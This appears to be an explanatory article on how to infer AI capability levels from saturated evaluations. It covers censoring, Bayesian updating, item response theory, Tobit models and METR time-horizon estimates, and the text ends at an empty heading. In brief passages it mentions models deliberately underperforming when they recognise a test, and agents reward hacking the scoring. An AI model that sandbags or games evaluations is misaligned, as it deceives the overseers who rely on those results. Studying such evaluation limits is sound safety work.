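# Inference from ceiling effects on AI capability tests

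## What it means for a model to reach the top of a capability test

Companies that build large AI models test each new one for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research, and use the results to decide how strong its safeguards must be. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that one set of these tests had become too easy. The model beat the marks for top human performance on Anthropic's suite of automated AI research tasks, so the company says the suite "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds of interest".

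Anthropic still judged, on other evidence, that the model had not crossed the threshold. A model that solves the hardest tasks in a test is at least about as capable as those tasks require, but its score does not show how much more capable it is. This problem is now common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a study that found high or very high saturation in twenty-nine of sixty widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that once several models come close to perfect scores, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them and loses much of its use for decisions about safety.

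### Levels, thresholds and ladders

A model's capability level, written θ (theta) in formulas, is the quantity that testers want to know but cannot observe directly. In worked examples, it helps to measure θ as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A model with θ = 4 hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The evaluation organisation METR calls this length the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the hours, which are often misread, describe how hard the task is, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

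The threshold, T, is the capability level at which a developer or regulator would require stronger safeguards. Developers rarely state it in hours. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the ability to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or to accelerate AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Converting that to a number on the same scale as θ requires judgment, and people can disagree widely about the result.

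A task ladder is a set of tasks ordered by difficulty, and each level is a rung. One of Anthropic's tasks, in which the model must make a computational routine run faster, has thresholds that work like rungs. A fourfold speedup counts as equivalent to one hour of human work, a 200-fold speedup to eight hours, and a 300-fold speedup to forty. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. The speedup has no maximum, but the conversion into human hours stops at forty, so the result shows only that the speedup is equivalent to at least forty hours of human work.

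Most tests saturate when a model reaches the ceiling by solving every task at the hardest difficulty level, or every solvable one, so that a better model could not score higher. Some test sets contain faulty tasks that no model could pass. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise notes that a test can saturate below its nominal maximum score; the sign of this is that the best systems' scores bunch together.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this kind of testing. They ordered tests by severity on a single scale and estimated how dangerous a system is by the most severe test it passed. They also assumed that a system always fails tests above its true level. Under that assumption, the estimate can be too low but never too high, and once a system's true level exceeds the hardest test, every further gain in capability increases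 the error. Real AI systems don't fit this ordering exactly, since they pass some hard tasks and fail some easy ones, but underestimation is the error that matters when a test saturates.

### Why a failure reassures more than a pass alarms

Anthropic had used its research tasks as a rule-out test, which tests for skills that a dangerous capability probably requires. A model that cannot do the tasks therefore probably lacks the capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) names two premises behind this kind of reasoning: that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see precursors before the dangerous capability arrives.

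Neither premise helps much when the model passes, because a model with one necessary skill may still lack others. Luca Righetti's *dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) uses biological weapons as an example. On a test of specialist biology questions with answers that were hard to find online, AI models did as well as PhD students who could look things up. But making a virus takes more than knowing facts. A harder test asked models to work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong, and they did far worse than PhD researchers, which was reassuring. If the next model passes that test too, a layperson might still not know what to ask it, or might lack the manual skill to act on the answer. Each pass removes one reason for reassurance but leaves the others. How reassuring those are is disputed. One reader, having learned to use a pipette in high school, replied to Righetti that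 manual skill was "a very thin line of defense".

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris in early 2025 as predicting that "inability arguments", arguments that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, would fail within the next year. Anthropic's card appeared a little over a year later, and his prediction was right for at least this suite.

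A failure is strong evidence that a model lacks a capability only if a capable model would very probably have passed, which depends partly on how often the testers tried. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* treats this as a hypothesis test of whether the true success rate lies below some limit, given the number of attempts and successes. Twenty attempts without a success cannot exclude a true rate of almost 14 percent at the usual 5 percent standard. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, excluding a rate of 1 percent takes 299 trials without a success. A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose, in which case more attempts do not help.

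### Readings at the end of a scale

A scale that stops at 150 kilograms gives the same reading for a person who weighs 151 and a person who weighs 200. From that reading, we can tell that the person weighs at least 150 kilograms, but not how much more. Statisticians call such a measurement a censored observation. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, describe ceiling effects in psychological tests the same way: the recorded score equals the true score when the true score is below the maximum, and equals the maximum otherwise.

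Researchers often treat the top score on a test as a true value. Wang and Li cite a review of psychological and educational research in which more than 57 percent of the articles comparing averages with *t*-tests did this, ignoring ceiling effects, so their averages came out too low. Somebody tracking AI progress would make the same mistake by recording a test's top level as the capability of every model that reaches it. Their chart would appear to show progress stopping at that level, even if models kept improving.

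Truncation is a different problem, in which the cases beyond the limit are missing altogether. If ten people step on the scale and three get a reading of 150, the data are censored, but they still show that three people weigh at least that much. If the attendant throws away those three readings, the data are truncated, and the seven remaining weights do not show how many heavier people there were. Barchard and Russell (2023), in *Distorted correlations among censored data*, find both problems in the grades of graduate students. Most students get an A, so the grades do not separate the good from the very good (censoring), and rejected applicants have no graduate grades (truncation).

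A saturated capability test gives a censored observation if someone reports it. Anthropic's card leaves out the research tasks whose scores have a fixed maximum and explains that these tasks no longer distinguish between recent generations of models. Readers still learn something about those scores from this explanation. If developers dropped saturated tests without mentioning them, outsiders would have truncated data, because they would see only the tests on which models still fall short.

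If a scale reads 150, the person weighs at least 150, within a small error. A perfect test score gives a less certain lower limit on a model's ability, because a model can pass a hard task by luck or fail an easy one by accident. The limit therefore has to be stated in terms of probability.

### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Suppose that a developer, before running a test, gives a new model a 20 percent chance of being above the threshold. This is the prior. The probability after the result comes in is the posterior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20 percent becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule, the law for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes the form that Kaur applies to safety tests:

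posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model above the threshold gets a perfect score 98 percent of the time and a model below it does so half the time. A perfect score then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.50, or 1.96. It raises the developer's odds that the model is above the threshold from 0.25 to 0.49, and the probability from 20 percent to 33 percent. Anything less than a perfect score has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.50, or 0.04, which lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.01 and the probability to about 1 percent. In this example, an imperfect score is much stronger evidence against the claim than a perfect score is for it.

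This asymmetry comes from the numbers, not from Bayes' rule, and other tests have the opposite asymmetry. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. A result with no harmful outputs multiplies the odds that the model is the more harmful one by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence, because both models would usually get that result. A single harmful output multiplies the odds by 1.54. More generally, Kaur argues that a procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, even 90 percent of the time, provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. Rule-out tests get closer to this condition as models improve, because the likelihood ratio of a perfect score approaches 1 when nearly every model below the threshold can also get one.

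### The curve that links capability to passing

To replace the invented 98 and 50 percent with better numbers, one needs a rule for how the chance of passing a task depends on the capability level. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. For a task that takes a person time t:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·d)), where d = log₂(θ / t)

Here d is the number of doublings that separate the model's level from the length of the task. A model with θ = 64 hours facing a 16-hour task is two doublings ahead, so d = 2. At d = 0 the chance is one half, which is how θ got its definition. The number a is the discrimination of the task, that is, how sharply the chance of passing changes with the capability level. Each extra doubling multiplies the odds of passing by e^a, or about 2.7 when a = 1. For a single 16-hour task the formula gives:

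| Capability level θ | Chance of passing, a = 1 | Chance of passing, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12% | 2% |
| 8 hours | 27% | 12% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 73% | 88% |
| 64 hours | 88% | 98% |

METR fits a curve of this shape to each AI agent's results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The curve is an average over tasks that differ a good deal. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 percent figure therefore reflects differences between tasks more than chance on each attempt, and running the same task again often adds little information.

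Logistic curves are also the basis of item response theory, a family of statistical models that place test-takers and test items on one scale of ability and difficulty. These models estimate an item's difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures, whereas METR uses human working time, and the two measures do not always agree. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AI systems. Elsewhere, each doubling added roughly the same difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. So doublings are a reasonable unit for long tasks, but nobody can check this beyond the longest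 task in the data, where the threshold lies.

### Two ways to misread a perfect score

With these pieces the problem fits in one expression:

P(θ ≥ T | perfect score)

It is the probability that the model's capability is at or above the threshold, given that the model has solved everything on the ladder. People get this probability wrong in two opposite ways.

The probability that a model is above the threshold given a perfect score can be much lower than the probability of a perfect score given that the model is above the threshold. In the example with the 20 percent prior, the first was 33 percent and the second was 98 percent, so two out of three models with the same record would be below the threshold. Some people confuse the two probabilities and treat a perfect score as proof that the model has crossed the threshold. A developer may still decide that a 33 percent chance calls for stronger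 safeguards, but that is a decision about acceptable risk and doesn't require believing that the model has crossed the threshold.

If falling short would have lowered the probability, a perfect score has to raise it, so it is also an error to dismiss a perfect score as uninformative because the test has stopped being useful. This follows because a prior has to equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each result was beforehand. In the example, the model had a 60 percent chance of a perfect score and a 40 percent chance of falling short, and 60 percent of 33 plus 40 percent of 1 is about 20, the original probability. The increase can be small, especially when hardly anyone expected the model to fall short. Mythos Preview's immediate predecessors had already passed the marks on Anthropic's research tasks, so their results had already provided most of the information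 in its own.

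## What a perfect score says about the level of capability

Suppose that the hardest rung of a ladder has five tasks, each of which takes a skilled person 16 hours, and a model passes all five. If the results are independent for a model at a given capability level, the chance of a perfect score is the product of the separate chances of passing:

L(θ) = P₁(θ) × P₂(θ) × … × Pₙ(θ)

L(θ) is the likelihood of the perfect score, or how probable that score would be at each capability level. It is not the probability of the level itself, which also depends on a prior. When the tasks are equally hard, the product is P(θ) multiplied by itself n times. The logistic curve with a discrimination of a = 1 gives these values for rungs of 5 and 35 tasks:

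| Capability level θ | One 16-hour task | All 5 tasks | All 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 32 hours | 73% | 21% | under 0.01% |
| 64 hours | 88% | 53% | 1% |
| 128 hours | 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 256 hours | 98% | 91% | 53% |
| 1,024 hours | 99.8% | 99% | 92% |

Every factor in the product rises with θ, so the likelihood does too, but it flattens out as it nears 1. On the five-task rung, raising the level from 16 hours to 32 makes a perfect score almost seven times as probable. Two doublings from 256 hours to 1,024 make it only 8 percent more probable. A perfect score is therefore good evidence against a level of 16 hours but almost no help in choosing between 256 and 1,024.

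The usual way to estimate capability from test results is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the level at which the observed result would have been most probable. No such level exists for a perfect score, because a higher level always makes the score slightly more probable, so the estimate is infinite. This problem is common in exam statistics. *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction* uses the example of a 25-question test on which the estimates for scores of 0 and 25 are both infinite, and replaces them with the estimates for scores of 0.3 and 24.7.

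A perfect score is more informative about the lower end of the model's capability. A model at about 18 hours would pass all five tasks 5 percent of the time, and a weaker model would do so less often. The score therefore puts the model above 18 hours by the usual 5 percent standard. This limit is not certain, because about 3 percent of models at 16 hours would also get a perfect score.

With 35 tasks, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 85 hours, even though no task in the test is longer than 16 hours. The limit is this high because the calculation assumes a logistic curve, on which a model can be that reliable on 16-hour tasks only if it can also do much longer ones. If a = 2, the limit falls to 37 hours. A model whose reliability was very high up to 16 hours and dropped sharply soon afterwards would violate this assumption, but its perfect score would not show it.

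### Finite estimates from a perfect score

Testing organisations have to report some number for a candidate who gets everything right. One solution, from Bayesian statistics, is to multiply the likelihood by a prior distribution over ability and report the average or the peak of the result. *Neural Network Copulas for Generating Synthetic Test Data Preserving Psychometric Properties* uses the average partly because it stays finite for extreme response patterns.

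However, the prior determines much of the answer. Suppose that, before the five-task test, an evaluator considers levels of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 hours equally likely. After a perfect score, the average level, taken in doublings, is about 80 hours. A second evaluator, who also includes 256 and 512 hours and gives every level equal probability, gets about 184 hours from the same five passes. Their estimates differ by more than a factor of two because the first evaluator ruled out levels above 128 hours in advance.

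Warm's *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory* derives a method that needs no prior about the candidate. It multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the test's information, which measures how precisely the test can estimate ability at each level. When all the tasks are equally difficult, the information is greatest where the chance of passing is one half and shrinks towards zero for a model that passes nearly everything. After a perfect score, the weighted likelihood therefore rises with ability and then falls, and the estimate is the ability at its peak. Magis and Verhelst's *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* (2016) proves that this estimate is finite for every pattern of answers on a test of any length.

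For n equal tasks, all passed, the peak is at the level where the odds of passing one task are 2n + 1 to 1. Five tasks give odds of 11 to 1, or 84 hours if a = 1 and 37 hours if a = 2. Thirty-five tasks give odds of 71 to 1, or about 307 hours if a = 1. Warm proved that his method is less biased than maximum likelihood, so it is a sensible choice for scoring a large group of candidates. But every model with a perfect score on the same tasks gets the same estimate, because the estimate depends only on the tasks.

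*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) reanalyses a five-question section of the American law school admission test on a scale from 0 (no task in the domain mastered) to 1 (all of them mastered). The 298 people with perfect scores had an estimated mastery of 67, 75 or 100 percent, depending on the estimator. Choi advises against reporting the maximum-likelihood value, 100 percent, and argues that any such figure is meaningful only if its uncertainty is reported too. The same applies to a capability estimate based on a saturated rung.

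### The Tobit model

When only some of the scores in a data set are at the ceiling, the others can help. The economist James Tobin published the standard method in 1958, and it now goes by the name of the Tobit model. It assumes that the true scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it gives a different likelihood to each kind of observation:

score y below the ceiling: (1/σ) · φ((y − μ)/σ)

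score at the ceiling b: 1 − Φ((b − μ)/σ)

The first expression is the height of the bell curve at the recorded score. The second is the area under the curve from b upwards, because the true score could be anywhere in that region. The μ and σ that maximize the product of these terms are estimates for the true scores rather than the recorded ones.

A made-up series of AI models shows what goes wrong without this correction. Five successive models have true levels of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, but the test stops at 16, so their recorded levels are 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16. If these are treated as exact, their geometric mean is about 10.6 hours instead of the true 16, and a straight line fitted to them on a log scale rises by half a doubling per model, which is half the true rate. A Tobit analysis treats the last three results only as "at least 16 hours", so the true rate of one doubling per model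 is consistent with all five.

UCLA OARC's *Tobit models* notes that ordinary regression on censored scores is inconsistent, meaning the error need not disappear as the sample grows. Wang and Li measured the error in simulations of people tested twice, where the true gain was half a standard deviation and 10 to 30 percent of people hit the ceiling on the first test. Treating the ceiling as an exact value understated the gain by 14 to 73 percent, while Tobit estimates by maximum likelihood were off by less than 3 percent. Large samples could even make the conclusions worse. One set of simulations with 500 people had no true gain, but scores were more spread out on the second test, so the ceiling cut more off them. With 30 percent of people at the ceiling on the first test, the ordinary method found a statistically significant difference 99 percent of the time.

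In their less dramatic real example, 96 young adults tried to recall a list of 12 words on two occasions. A third of them got the maximum score the first time, and about 42 percent did the second time. The recorded averages differed by 0.18 words, which was not statistically significant, while the Tobit estimate of the difference was 0.38 words, which was just significant.

The Tobit model can do this because the scores of people below the ceiling show where the bell curve lies and how wide it is. With a single AI model that has a perfect score, there are no scores below the ceiling to use. The likelihood is 1 − Φ((b − μ)/σ), which keeps rising towards 1 as μ increases, so the estimate of μ is again infinite. Going further requires data from other models or other tasks, and an assumption about how they relate to this one.

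### How much the number of tasks matters

There is also a simpler question, which needs no capability scale at all: how often would the model fail on tasks like these? If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect under study. They warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless from limited data of this kind. For capability tests the warning applies to passes:

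| Tasks passed, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 35 | 8% |
| 100 | 3% |

A model that has passed five out of five tasks could still fail almost half of similar tasks. Beyond about 30 tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, where n is the number of tasks, so halving the bound takes twice as many tasks.

The textbook error bar shows no uncertainty around a perfect score. It is based on the standard error √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed pass rate and n is the number of questions. At p̂ = 1 this is zero, so the interval runs from 100 percent to 100 percent, even for a test with three questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using this method for any benchmark with fewer than a few hundred questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95 percent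 intervals in their simulations contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. For five passes out of five, the lower limit on the pass rate is 57 percent with the Wilson interval and 54 percent with the Bayesian one. For 35 out of 35, both give 90 percent, so the choice between them hardly matters.

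Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a participant finds and exploits weaknesses in a system to retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 of these challenges, and the model succeeded in all 350 trials.

With n = 350, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.9 percent on the model's average failure rate across those 35 challenges. Each challenge had only ten trials, so the bound for any one of them is 26 percent. For a new challenge of the same kind, the relevant n is 35 rather than 350, and the bound is 8 percent. Suppose there were 8 percent of such challenges that the model would always fail. A random sample of 35 would still contain none of these about 5 percent of the time, and running the same sample ten times, or a thousand times, would not change that.

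Even the 8 percent is optimistic, because the 35 challenges were not a random sample. They came from four competitions, and Anthropic left out the other five challenges for infrastructure reasons. The bound also does not cover harder tasks. The same model scored 83 percent on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that require reproducing known flaws in real open-source software. Outside testers found that it could not complete a simulated attack on an operational technology network, the kind that controls industrial equipment. A perfect Cybench score was compatible with both results. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about the best current models.

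### Tasks that are passed or failed together

All these bounds assume independence, and the tasks in a test often resemble one another. If several tasks depend on the same trick, a model that knows the trick passes them all, and the evaluator has learned roughly one thing several times. A standard approximation for the effective number of tasks is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks in each group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. At ρ = 0 every task counts in full, and at ρ = 1 each group counts as one task. Suppose that 35 tasks fall into four groups of about nine, with ρ = 0.2. The effective number of tasks is then about 14, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 8 percent to about 20 percent. With ρ = 1 the effective number is four, and the bound is 53 percent.

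Repeated trials are the extreme case, where each task forms its own group of ten. If Mythos Preview, like GPT-5 in METR's tests, mostly gets the same result each time it repeats a task, ρ is close to 1 and 350 trials give little more information than 35.

Anthropic found a strong correlation of this kind in another test, in which the model had to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Each of the 250 trials gave the model one of 50 crash categories as a starting point, with five trials per category, but almost every successful run used the same two bugs. Counting 250 separate successes would therefore have badly overstated the variety of the evidence. When Anthropic removed the two bugs and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models, and it used four distinct bugs across both versions.

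A perfect score gives no information about how correlated the task results are. The usual correction, clustered standard errors, depends on whether results within the same group of tasks tend to fall above or below the average together. Bowyer and colleagues found that this method gives unreliable intervals on small benchmarks. With a perfect score, no result differs from the average, so every term in the formula is zero and the error bar again has zero width. An evaluator who wants a value for ρ has to estimate it from weaker models that failed some of the tasks, and then assume that the same value applies to the model with the perfect score.

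### Ceilings below 100 percent

Faulty tasks, such as those with a wrong answer key or a grader that rejects correct work, can put the ceiling below a perfect score. Item response theory allows for this by adding two numbers to the logistic curve:

P(pass) = g + (u − g) / (1 + e^(−a·d))

The lower limit, g, is the chance of passing by guessing. The upper limit, u, is the chance that an arbitrarily capable model passes, which is 1 for a sound task. Small shortfalls from 1 add up across tasks. If u is 0.98 on each of 35 tasks, no model has more than a 49 percent chance of a perfect score.

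A completely broken task causes a worse problem, because it makes a censored result look like a measurement. Suppose a model passes 19 of 20 equally hard 16-hour tasks. With a = 1, the maximum likelihood estimate of its level is about 123 hours. If nobody could have passed the task it failed, its true record is 19 out of 19, the estimate is infinite, and the test has saturated without anyone noticing. Anthropic found errors of this type in Cybench, where the grading had marked some successful submissions as wrong, and warned that its corrected scores might not match those it had published before.

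The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model has to fix a fault or add a feature, and hidden tests check its code. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the problem never mentioned. One test ran only if the solution contained a function called get_annotation, a name a programmer would have had to guess.

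That percentage amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the full set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 percent. A score of 80.9 percent is about 3 points below that ceiling and about 19 points below a perfect score.

Models can score above 84 percent, though, because they had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case it recalled the software's release notes in its reasoning. A score near the ceiling can therefore include some problems that the model passed only because it had seen the answers. The audit also looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so it was bound to find overly strict tests but unlikely to find overly lenient ones.

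OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation within five months, on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best model had scored 80.3 percent, well above the roughly 70 percent that would be possible if no model could pass a broken task. Part of the explanation is that some faults make tasks too easy. Human reviewers judged that 9.4 percent of the tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Such faults raise scores, and passing a task that has one is weak evidence of capability.

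Having engineers read every task is expensive, but the pattern of results can show them which tasks to check first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to almost 21,000 multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks. Stronger models agree with the answer key more often than weaker models on sound questions, and less often on questions with a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore fitted the curve to each question with u = 1 and again with u = 0, and flagged the question if the second fit was better. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent had wrong keys. One key marked as correct an answer claiming that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others were carried over from older benchmarks.

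The 95 percent figure calls for some caution because another AI model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each key was correct by weighing the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, the method and the check on it could both be wrong. The method also works only when models disagree. Before fitting, Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 questions, 8 percent of the total, because every generative model gave the same answer. On most of these, that answer matched the key, and the method cannot distinguish an easy question from one where every model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

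## METR's time-horizon estimates near the top of the task suite

If a model scores near the ceiling of a test but still fails some of the hardest tasks, the usual methods give a finite estimate of its capability, rather than the infinite one a perfect score would produce. METR's time horizons for the strongest models of early 2026 were estimates of this kind, and they depended heavily on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve fitted to the results.

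### From tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50 percent time horizon and applied it to three collections of tasks. HCAST and RE-Bench contain longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the third collection contains 66 short tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The shortest tasks take about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

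METR first hires skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. If nobody finished or attempted a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. Estimates are most common among the long tasks, where METR had measured times for only 5 of 31.

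The AI agent then attempts every task six to eight times. A program scores each attempt as a pass or fail, and human reviewers check suspicious passes for reward hacking, in which the agent exploits the scoring instead of doing the task.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

This is the curve from the earlier examples, with the model's time horizon h replacing θ and a slope β replacing the discrimination a (a ≈ 0.69β). METR estimates h and β separately for each model by maximum likelihood. Many tasks are variations on each other, so METR groups them into about 80 families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

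The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, such as h × (1/4)^(1/β) for 80 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, the 50 percent horizon was about 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon was about 70 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6, or a discrimination of a = 0.4. Each doubling of task length therefore cut the model's odds of success by about a third, compared with almost two-thirds in the earlier examples with a = 1.

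Finally, METR uses a bootstrap to calculate the interval around the estimate. It draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, with some families appearing more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results make up the 95 percent interval. This interval measures how much the estimate would change if METR had used other tasks of the same general kind.

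### Why the upper limit moves first

Suppose that a model passes seven of the ten 16-hour tasks on a test, and that a = 1. Its estimated level is about 29 hours. With five passes the estimate would be 16 hours, and with nine it would be 73. Gaining two passes changes the estimate more than losing two because the curve flattens as the success rate approaches 100 percent.

The resulting bootstrap interval is lopsided. If each redrawn task has a 70 percent chance of being a pass, almost 3 percent of the redrawn sets contain no failures, and each of those sets gives an infinite estimate. That is more than the 2.5 percent that a 95 percent interval leaves out at the top, so the interval has no upper limit. Its lower limit is about 12 hours. METR's suite also contains many shorter tasks, and the model's failures on some of them usually keep the estimate finite. The upper limit still depends mostly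 on how many of the few failures on long tasks each draw includes.

METR's published intervals follow this pattern. The first four rows below come from the January 2026 release, and the last comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written by a METR researcher:

| Model | Time horizon (hours) | Interval (hours) | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
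| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 2.3 | 5.5 |

For the two weakest models, the interval is about equally wide in both directions. In relative terms, the lower limit for Opus 4.6 is only a little further from the estimate than it is for those models, but the upper limit is more than five times the estimate. Opus 4.6 had not completely saturated the suite. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

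Cotra did not take the figure of 12 hours literally, and wrote that capability levels in this range were very hard to distinguish. Even so, by early March her January forecast that the best model's horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026 seemed much too conservative to her. Her reaction was reasonable, because even the lower limit for Opus 4.6 was about equal to the estimate for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier.

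The next model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, was even harder to place. It reportedly had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, on a suite with only five tasks of 16 hours or more. When METR added the model to its time-horizons page on May 8, 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The upper limit of 55 hours is lower than the 66 for Opus 4.6, although the estimate is higher. Upper limits in this range are too unstable to compare, so this difference doesn't show that Mythos Preview has less room to be very capable.

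### How much the analysis can change the estimate

The bootstrap assumes that the curve has the right shape and that the task lengths are correct. In March 2026, METR tested how much its results depended on these and other choices. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model because it was closest to the end of the suite. Several of the alternatives gave a much lower estimate than the standard one:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
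|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes replaced by successes | 9 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The standard figure already includes a correction that METR made on March 3. The fitting procedure had mistakenly included regularization, a common technique that here penalized steep slopes and made every curve too shallow. Strong models pass most of the tasks, so a shallower curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, which made their estimated horizons too long. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

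The second row of the table shows the strangest result. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes or less. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. Failures on very easy tasks are extremely improbable under a steep logistic curve, so even a few of them make the fitted curve shallower, which keeps it above 50 percent for longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, and the 80 percent horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

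Results on the long tasks provide little evidence about which curve is right. At eight hours, the shallow curve implies a success rate of about 56 percent and the steeper one about 53 percent, too small a difference to detect with 31 tasks. At 30 hours, the rates are roughly 37 and 24 percent, but the suite has hardly any tasks of that length. The estimate of what the model can do on 12-hour tasks therefore depends partly on how often it fails tasks that take a minute.

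METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional careless failures and methods that assume no particular formula. The reasonable ones gave estimates for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50 percent horizon and a factor of 2 for the 80 percent horizon. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and used the rest to predict the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours. This is good evidence for the lower figure, but the comparison only tests predictions for the kinds of tasks METR already has.

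#### A few tasks with a large effect

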